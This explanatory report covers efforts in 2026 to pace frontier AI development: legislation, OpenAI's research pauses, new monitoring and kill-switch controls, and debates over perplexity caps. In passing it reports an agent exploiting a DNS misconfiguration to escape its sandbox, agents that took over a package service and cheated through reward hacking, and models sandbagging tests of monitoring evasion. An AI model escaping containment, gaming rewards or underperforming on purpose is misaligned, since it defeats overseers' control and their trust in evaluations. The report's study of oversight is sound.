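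The bill also does not mention training. An order could end public access to a model or stop researchers from running it, which might delay the next model if the lab relied on the old one for research. But the bill does not clearly let the secretary forbid a company from training a stronger model. It would add a useful power to stop the use of a dangerous system in an emergency, but it would not limit how fast labs build new ones.

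The fine of $20 million a day is large, but it may not deter every company. It adds up to $7.3 billion a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's valuation, which Forkast puts at roughly $965 billion. A company that expected to gain a decisive lead might pay the fine, though most would also fear a lawsuit by the attorney general.

Lieu said in August that Congress had to pass the bill by the end of the year, according to an article on his office's site, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Any bill that has not become law lapses when a new Congress begins in January 2027.

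### Laws on disclosure and testing

State laws require less of the labs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Illinois has passed a similar law that will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

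These laws mainly require disclosure, though Illinois will also require testing by outsiders. None limits how fast companies can develop AI. They could still help a slowdown, because incident reports and audits make it easier to notice when a lab breaks a commitment. But a $1 million fine would not deter a company from racing, even if it were certain to be caught.

The European Union can do more to delay a product. In August it gained powers to inspect models due for release there, restrict their access to its market and fine their developers. Losing European sales might make a lab more careful, but the lab could still train models and sell them elsewhere.

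### The White House accord and Britain's compact

The Trump administration continued to rely on voluntary commitments. On September 29 Trump and six companies signed an accord on what he calls super intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia as taking part in the White House meeting.

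*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes the accord as "morally binding", and the administration left open whether to turn it into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which fairly describes its effect on speed. Still, the accord showed that rivals could make a joint safety commitment with the president's approval, and Amodei wrote that it supported steps similar to embedded evaluators. If the companies follow through, they will have some of the inspection in place that a later slowdown would need.

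By November Amodei wanted a slowdown required by law, whereas his July proposal had relied on permission and voluntary promises. The law he outlined would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over their own development entirely. He still thought that stopping AI development altogether was neither possible nor desirable.

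On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says it would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses of AI, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which is the petitioners' main fear. But the proposal consists of principles, with no stated limit on the speed of development and no penalty for exceeding one. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain was unlikely to impose its own limit first.

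## What OpenAI did after July

No law limited how fast OpenAI could develop AI models in 2026, so after Altman's interview the company decided for itself how much to slow down. Between July and October it halted parts of its research three times and postponed a release. The halts mostly affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and strengthening the behaviour that earns rewards. By mid-November OpenAI had also released two new flagship models.

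| Date (2026) | What OpenAI held back | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the attack | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access; the prototype, permanently | Limited code execution, after a short interruption |
| August 7 | Astra's release; Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Astra work that met the rules |
| Announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, with no end date | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products |
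| September 3 | | Release of GPT-6 Astra |
| September 6 | | Work towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Models already on sale |
| Reported October 23 | Internet access during frontier training | Frontier training offline |
| Mid-November | | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| December 2 | | Personal agents for subscribers paying $20 a month |

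### What stopped in July

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, is the best evidence of what the company halted in July. The halt covered research runs with code or internet tools, regardless of which frontier model was involved.

OpenAI restored a limited, more secure way to run code "fairly quickly", then went through the remaining jobs one by one. Some resumed under the new controls and others needed changes first. OpenAI gave no end date for this process, so the length of the July halt is unknown.

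Altman's statement "We paused training" was true of much of OpenAI's agent training, but not of all its training. The halt OpenAI described would not have affected models that were only learning to predict text, because that work does not involve running code or using tools. Axios's report that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause "its own model training" was therefore too broad.

OpenAI deactivated the prototype as a separate step. OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 28 that it had also encrypted the model and restricted research access to it. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that this had slowed or stopped some research. Deactivation would have stopped staff from experimenting with the prototype, but OpenAI could still train other models.

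### The Astra delay and the August pause

Altman had been previewing Astra in Washington. On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

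OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security rules and let the rest continue under monitoring. It also told the Trump administration that it would delay Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk. Earlier that week Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

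Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the delay partly fulfilled the framework's old promise of a halt at the Critical level. OpenAI deserves some credit for keeping a difficult promise, especially since Anthropic had softened a similar one in February. But on August 18 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. The company can make its rules stricter or looser, so they restrain it only as long as its leaders want them to.

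The same day, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. It did not say when the two weeks began, so they may overlap with the July halt. OpenAI had yet to move many Astra jobs to more secure systems and was moving safety and alignment work first. According to Forlini, other research and work on customer products continued.

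OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run also remained on hold. The company said it would first use smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models were aligned. This is the best evidence that OpenAI slowed down to do more than make repairs, because a stronger sandbox alone would not have shown whether the models were aligned. But OpenAI did not say when the run had been due to start or how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not tell how long the hold delayed it.

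The new monitoring slows research a little for as long as it operates. A detector checks the model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text, and passes suspicious cases to larger AI systems to investigate. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored runs. With a fixed supply of chips, a lab could therefore do about a sixth less of this work. A lab whose computing power grew by 10% a month would make up the loss in two months.

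Anthropic did not pause. Four days earlier it had published a 186-page report arguing that it would not need to pause if it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had slowed some of its work without a matching promise from its closest rival, which the simple model of two racing labs does not predict.

One explanation for the pause is that a lab can lose staff by racing. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more researchers would have left without a pause. Several people responsible for safety had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Freedman added that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the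 pause a positive sign. She takes pacing to mean that labs give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than wait for a fixed period.

### From "may have to" to "need to"

Altman's language became more definite in August. On July 29, he had told reporters that there was a need to pace development as models became more capable. In the week before August 18, he told the journalist Alex Heath, "I think it is a good time to slow down," when discussing OpenAI's own decision to do so, according to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

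Altman's reason had also changed. In July he wanted to give society time to strengthen its defenses, but in August he attributed the decision to research showing "various degrees of misalignment" in OpenAI's own models.

Axios took a post by Altman on X as a sign that Astra itself was misaligned. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both could be true, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still fall short of what its developers want. In late August, ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) quoted Altman admitting that "we clearly had some missteps as a company".

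On September 6, Pachocki (2026) went further in *An Alien Mind*, writing that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution" and that OpenAI would unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the field had shared safety standards, which he wanted to become mandatory. He also expected progress to depend increasingly on how well people could monitor models, which was becoming harder.

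Yet Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier. He wrote that OpenAI could have made its models better at mathematical research, but gave that less priority because self-improvement and automated alignment research were more urgent. He stressed that he was not recommending that the whole field accelerate greatly. He thought OpenAI should keep up with the race while trying to get everyone to slow down.

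In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) found the argument circular, because Pachocki's best reason for training smarter models quickly was to defend against other AI. The argument is not strictly circular, since a lab could use its existing models to build defences while it delays stronger ones. But Pachocki did not explain how OpenAI would choose when caution was a reason to slow down and defence was a reason to speed up.

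Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gave a partial answer in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that if OpenAI could not meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of capabilities, the standards should come first. He wanted Congress to make safety requirements mandatory and governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. In the meantime, he proposed that labs voluntarily develop standards together.

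Lehane also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. This was a real change given OpenAI's lobbying record, but critics had reason to compare the endorsements with what the company's lobbyists did. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Lehane wrote that OpenAI supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. The company may have changed its position, or it may have supported audits while opposing the terms of a particular proposal.

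At a staff meeting, Altman then discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report of September 11. Siddiqui thought agreement with competitors might be hard to reach. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, but it did so because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity, not to slow development.

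On September 12, Altman went further than his earlier "may have to" and agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", describing a present need for the whole field. Three days later, he promised to slow down without waiting for Congress, but he did not specify a rate of progress or a capability level at which OpenAI would stop.

### The September pause

Five days after that promise, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because an agent had made a small escape, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's disclosures. During a training exercise that involved searching for information, the agent found a faulty setting in the system that translates website names into network addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot.

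OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. If the alarm had the highest priority, that was much longer than the 30 minutes allowed by the rule OpenAI had announced in August. The company resumed training on October 1, after investigating the cause and adding two independent barriers.

By September, OpenAI was responding much more strongly to warnings than it had in July. In early July, it restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of its package service. In September, it stopped work on its best models for 11 days because one agent had limited access to the internet.

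The pause was still for repairs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded one of the groups behind the July petition, had already told Fortune (2026) in early September that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought companies still lacked serious preventive controls. OpenAI's next pause was just as ad hoc, because the company had not told outsiders beforehand what would start or end a pause.

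### New controls on research

During the September pause, OpenAI proposed a more predictable procedure. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

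In October, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training. This removes one way for models to escape, but makes it harder to train agents to search the web. OpenAI would have to give the agents stored or simulated pages instead, which may slow that training.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's development into research, use by employees and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It has its strongest models continually attack the barriers around its research systems to find weaknesses. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may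 stop training or withhold a release if the evidence of safety falls short.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop the job. The output is also cut off automatically if the system itself fails. Because the 35 seconds start only after the decision, the system would not have shortened the time staff spent deciding in September. It does not slow research unless someone uses it, though it may make people more willing to stop a run for a short check.

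The controls loosen once employees start using a model for their ordinary work. The model can then access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk and monitors all such use.

### What kept its speed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after it announced the delay. Kahn reported that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had not published a release date before August, so the length of the delay is unknown. Customers waited just under four extra weeks if Astra would otherwise have been ready on August 7, and less if it still needed other work.

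OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper version, GPT-6.2 Sol, in mid-November. By November 17 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so OpenAI had evidently stayed near the front despite its pauses.

The company also kept adding agents that act for their users. In September it launched Dots, personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. On December 2 it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune. Altman's remarks did not rule out new products, but agents with access to email and payment accounts add to the risks that society has to harden itself against.

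In mid-August, around the time OpenAI announced that its largest run was on hold, its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work, and the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on agents. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

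A record number of experiments is compatible with a pause in the largest ones. OpenAI had said it would use smaller runs in the meantime, and those could have raised the number. But researchers use small experiments to learn what to include in a large run, so much of the work behind the next model continued.

OpenAI also kept its 2028 goal for an automated AI researcher, although it admitted in September that it did not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. On September 8, five days after Astra's release, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. So OpenAI had already built Astra's successor, or something close to it, by the time Altman wrote that the field needed to slow down.

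### A slowdown or a series of repairs

Most of what OpenAI did fits the view that it paused only to repair its containment. In both July and September, it stopped work after an escape and resumed behind stronger barriers. It released Astra once it considered its safeguards adequate. This view also explains why the company could keep its 2028 goal, since repairing its sandboxes gave it no reason to change that goal.

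The delay to the largest training run does not fit so well, because OpenAI was waiting for evidence about how its models behaved. Altman's explanation that the models were misaligned does not fit well either, and the monitoring requirements and safety reviews continue after each repair. Together these are good evidence that OpenAI slowed parts of its research for the sake of alignment, but weak evidence that it slowed its models' overall improvement.

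The two pauses of known length total 25 days, about a fifth of the time between the July interview and the end of November. The pauses covered different work, and researchers could do other things while they waited, so the total doesn't mean that OpenAI's research slowed by a fifth.

None of these pauses was for the reason Altman originally gave for slowing development. OpenAI resumed work once it was satisfied with its own safeguards, regardless of whether hospitals or software maintainers had caught up. Its early-access programme for vetted cybersecurity experts is closer to what he described in July, but it controls who can use a model and does not slow research.

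Better evidence could show whether the slowdown was more than temporary:

- **Computing power used for frontier training each month.** If it fell in August and stayed below its earlier trend, OpenAI slowed down in substance. If it soon returned to the trend, the company was probably making repairs. OpenAI does not publish this figure.
- **The history of the largest run.** Its planned and actual start dates would show how long OpenAI waited, and the evidence it relied on would show why it went ahead. The August announcement contained none of this.
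- **Gaps between releases.** These are public, but there are too few to show a trend. GPT-6 Astra came eight weeks after the public release of GPT-5.6, and GPT-6.2 about ten weeks after that. The government had also held up GPT-5.6, which made the gap before Astra look shorter.
- **Experiments per researcher, with their size.** OpenAI has published a trend in the number up to mid-August. Figures for late September would show how much work the second pause stopped, but only if they distinguished small tests from large runs.

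According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), when OpenAI proposed shared limits on AI on November 30, it also disclosed how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time. The company described its pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage. The perplexity figures may be a poor measure of that disadvantage, because reinforcement learning can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text.

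The outside evaluators whom Altman promised to admit in September could examine the internal records. To tell whether OpenAI had delayed anything, they would need to compare its current work with its plans from before July.

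## What would be slowed, and how it could be measured

In July, Altman spoke of pacing "the rate of AI development" but did not say how to measure that rate, which anyone limiting it would have to decide. In mid-November, Leicht (2026) still wrote of pacing, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that "no one knows what that means". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had defined it in August as controlling when developers build AI above a chosen level of capability (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Governments or labs could do that by limiting what goes into building a model or what the finished model can do.

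| What to limit | What the limit slows | Who could check it | How a lab could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per training run | The largest training runs | Auditors with data centre records | More efficient methods; several smaller runs |
| Share of computing power spent on making models more capable | Training and experiments together | Auditors with a log of every job | Relabelling the work; using unreported chips |
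| Time between releases | Public access | Anyone | Keeping new models for internal use |
| Use of new models for research inside the lab | AI's help in building its successor | Auditors or evaluators inside the lab | Secret use; working with a model only slightly weaker |
| Measured capability | The models themselves | Testers with access to the models | Lowering the score without weakening the model |

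### Computing power

The size of a training run is fairly easy to check, but it is becoming a poor guide to what the model can do. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. A limit of 10^26 operations would not have restricted most of that year's Claude models.

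A lower limit on the computing power used in a training run would work for a while, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount needed halves every year, a run at a fixed limit can produce a model that would have needed four times as much computing power two years earlier. The limit would have to keep falling to hold capabilities steady, and whoever set it would have to know how fast the labs' secret methods were improving.

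The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the share of a company's total computing power used to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that cuts that share from about two-thirds to a fifth and uses most of the freed chips to serve customers. The cut would restrain small experiments as well as large runs, and the company could earn money from the chips it moved.

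Checking the share is much harder than checking one run. In their full proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) want each company to log every job, with its chip-hours and details such as the user, model and data, and an independent auditor to verify the log. They concede that their basic method would not withstand companies trying to cheat, but estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company limited to 15% might be using 21%.

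The auditor would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. A method for making agents follow instructions more reliably makes them both safer and more useful, so a company could honestly classify it as safety or capabilities research.

### Release dates and use inside the lab

Anyone can check how often a company releases models, but release dates do not show which models it is using internally. In December Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. 机器之心 reported that the November model was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Anthropic could have doubled the time between its releases without delaying work on any of the three.

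A limit on internal use would come closer to addressing what worried the July petitioners. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes two such limits, a lag and a freeze. Under a three-month lag, researchers in June could use models no more capable than those the lab had trained by March, and in July they could use April's. AI-assisted research could still accelerate, but later. Under a freeze, the models researchers use would stay at a fixed level of capability until somebody lifted the freeze.

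Either rule could apply to customers as well as the lab's own staff. If it covered only staff, a rival's researchers might be able to buy access to a model that its developer could not yet use for the same work.

To detect secret use, auditors would again need a record of what all the company's chips were doing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every limit on research inputs depends on such records, because a company can do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. A waiting period is therefore simpler to state than a cap on computing power but may need much the same inspection. elifland and romeo rated caps as similarly good or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

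### OpenAI's proposal of November 30

Altman returned to the subject on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. He and Greg Brockman wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Those limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

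Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that where the first limit is set should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman wanted every lab to accept the limits so that cautious ones would not fall behind. They gave no number for the first limit and did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

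In a short commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of what OpenAI had bound itself to that day. But a limit that can rise is still a limit if someone outside the lab decides when the conditions for raising it have been met. Banks and aircraft makers work under rules of this kind. The weakness is that Altman and Brockman didn't say who would make that decision.

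Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on a LessWrong post about the idea, wrote that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If that is right, an honest judge would hold labs at the first limit for a long time, and the labs would press for a more lenient judge.

The suggested measure was perplexity, which OpenAI called its "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had proposed it eight days earlier and published OpenAI's scores. Altman called that publication the most important thing OpenAI had put out in a while, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

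### What perplexity measures

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge quantity of text. To test it afterwards, researchers give it a text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

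perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n* )

If a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their negative natural logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The average is 1.39, and its exponential, the perplexity, is 4. A model that chose among four equally likely tokens each time would get the same score. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with a probability of 1 would score 1.

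Researchers usually skip the exponential and report the average itself, here 1.39, which they call log-perplexity or loss. Stronger models score lower, so labs would limit capability by agreeing not to train a model that scored below a set floor.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from this training in prediction, and that other methods mainly harness the result. He expects "further transformative capabilities", though he does not know which, when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2). He also expects models at that level to be harder to audit and better at recognising when they are being tested, so he wants labs to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

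The published scores make the proposal look urgent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The later rate is about seven times as fast, so six weeks brought as much progress as ten months had before.

Some of that change may come from the test, which uses text from OpenAI's own codebase. Newer models train more heavily on code, and the philosopher Toby Ord said the sharp bend might be an artefact. But a study of open-weight models found that the type of test text, such as code or web pages, made little difference, so the choice of text is probably not the whole explanation.

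Comparing perplexity between companies takes more care. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity. In the example above, the model gave the whole text a probability of 1/64. If another model gave the same text the same probability but split it into six tokens, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, even though it predicted the text no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were not hard.

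It is much harder to say what a given perplexity score means. No text is perfectly predictable, so perplexity has a lower bound, but nobody knows what that bound is or how capable a model near it would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Perplexity also compares models only with one another. To use it to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, as Altman and Brockman want, labs would need another test that both people and models can take.

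### Kaplan's objections

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing Anthropic's own scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes Pachocki's contribution and calls loss "an excellent research tool", but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable, because labs measure it before reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, and still scored below o1.

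Labs can also easily game perplexity by changing how they train the model or format the test. And a limit on loss would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which it wouldn't restrict. Kaplan thinks that could be more dangerous. OpenAI's experience in July supports him, since its review traced the agents' cheating to rewards they had earned during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his proposal, and he wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity alone. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best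 open-weight models overall. If the same is true of closed models, a perplexity limit would cut the speed of progress by about half at most. That estimate is uncertain, and progress could continue at anywhere from 35% to 75% of its usual speed.

Halving the speed of AI development would be a large slowdown. But Ivanov's models come from a period when labs were free to improve pretraining too. Under a limit, labs would put more money and better researchers into reinforcement learning, so development could be faster than he estimates. I have seen no good reply to this part of Kaplan's argument.

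The objection about gaming is easier to answer, though only with outside help. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any floor. A subtler change would work nearly as well. In the three-token example, lowering the last probability from 1/8 to one in a million raises the perplexity from 4 to 200, even if the model is just as good at everything a customer would pay for.

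An auditor could catch crude cheating by reading the training code and data, or by giving the model a little extra training to recover the missing ability. The auditor would also have to keep the test text secret, or a lab could train its model to do badly on it. Larsen and colleagues expect egregious cheating would usually be discovered and the standard could improve over time. They are less sure about changes a lab might make for honest reasons, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

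Larsen and colleagues worry more about overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused behind a limit. If researchers kept finding better training methods while a limit held for a year, the first training run after it was lifted could use a year of discoveries at once. A thief or someone who broke the limit could do the same earlier. Such a jump would be awkward for OpenAI, which long argued that society adapts better to small steps. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, because a delay is worthwhile unless the harm from the later acceleration outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and because almost every way of slowing AI builds up some overhang.

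Kaplan would measure overall capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on these measures with OpenAI and others. The last two are closer to the dangers that people want to limit, but they are hard to measure precisely. METR's estimate of research acceleration at Anthropic was too imprecise for a company to agree to stop because of it. A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of its ability to evade monitoring if it recognises the test. Perplexity has faults, but it yields a precise number and does not depend on how a model behaves after reinforcement learning.

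### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Unlike OpenAI's pauses in July and September, Anthropic's delay was not a response to an incident.

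Some readers doubted that Anthropic was giving up much. One asked whether it had just finished pretraining a new generation of models and would have moved to the next stage of training anyway. The unreleased November model had a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors, which is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't prove it, since Anthropic could have started another run immediately. Another reader replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee might expose it. Anthropic's original schedule would show whether its plans had changed, and the evaluators working inside the company could ask for it.

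Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable, though safety research can go ahead. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier lab to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. He calls the wait a "control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

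Amodei's legal version of the rule covers models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might give its own staff a series of slightly better models and claim that none was a significant improvement. Comparing each model with the one in use at the start of the period, instead of with the one just before it, would prevent this.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will lead to an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop, and that all progress halts during each wait, which gives a total delay of 84 days. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do, and objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait on its own.

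### Why six weeks might gain only two or three days

The AI Futures Project's model gives a still smaller figure. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that in the model the training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The figure is small because research continues. While pretraining is delayed, Anthropic's staff and its AI agents can keep running experiments, improving training methods and refining existing models with reinforcement learning. The January run can use everything they learn in the meantime, so it should produce a better model than the November run would have. Anthropic mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during the six-week delay. If that help would have made research 6% faster, the loss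 would be 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. This is only an illustration, not the calculation in the model.

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and in September 2026 Epoch put the trend in the best score at about 14 points a year. At that rate, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points (14 × 6/52), and two and a half days is about 0.1. Ivanov gives Epoch's trend as 16.6 points a year, which would make six weeks about 1.9 points.

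The larger figure is what the frontier would lose if all progress stopped for six weeks. Anthropic postponed one stage of one company's work, so most of that progress would still happen, and OpenAI and Google could raise the best score in the meantime. The two calculations also cover different things, since the index trend extends past progress in a straight line, whereas the AI Futures Project's model forecasts when AI will reach certain abilities and assumes that AI increasingly speeds up its own development.

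Outsiders could hardly detect even the larger effect, 1.6 points. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* gives an uncertainty range for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, of about 151.5 to 158.4, which is more than four times as wide.

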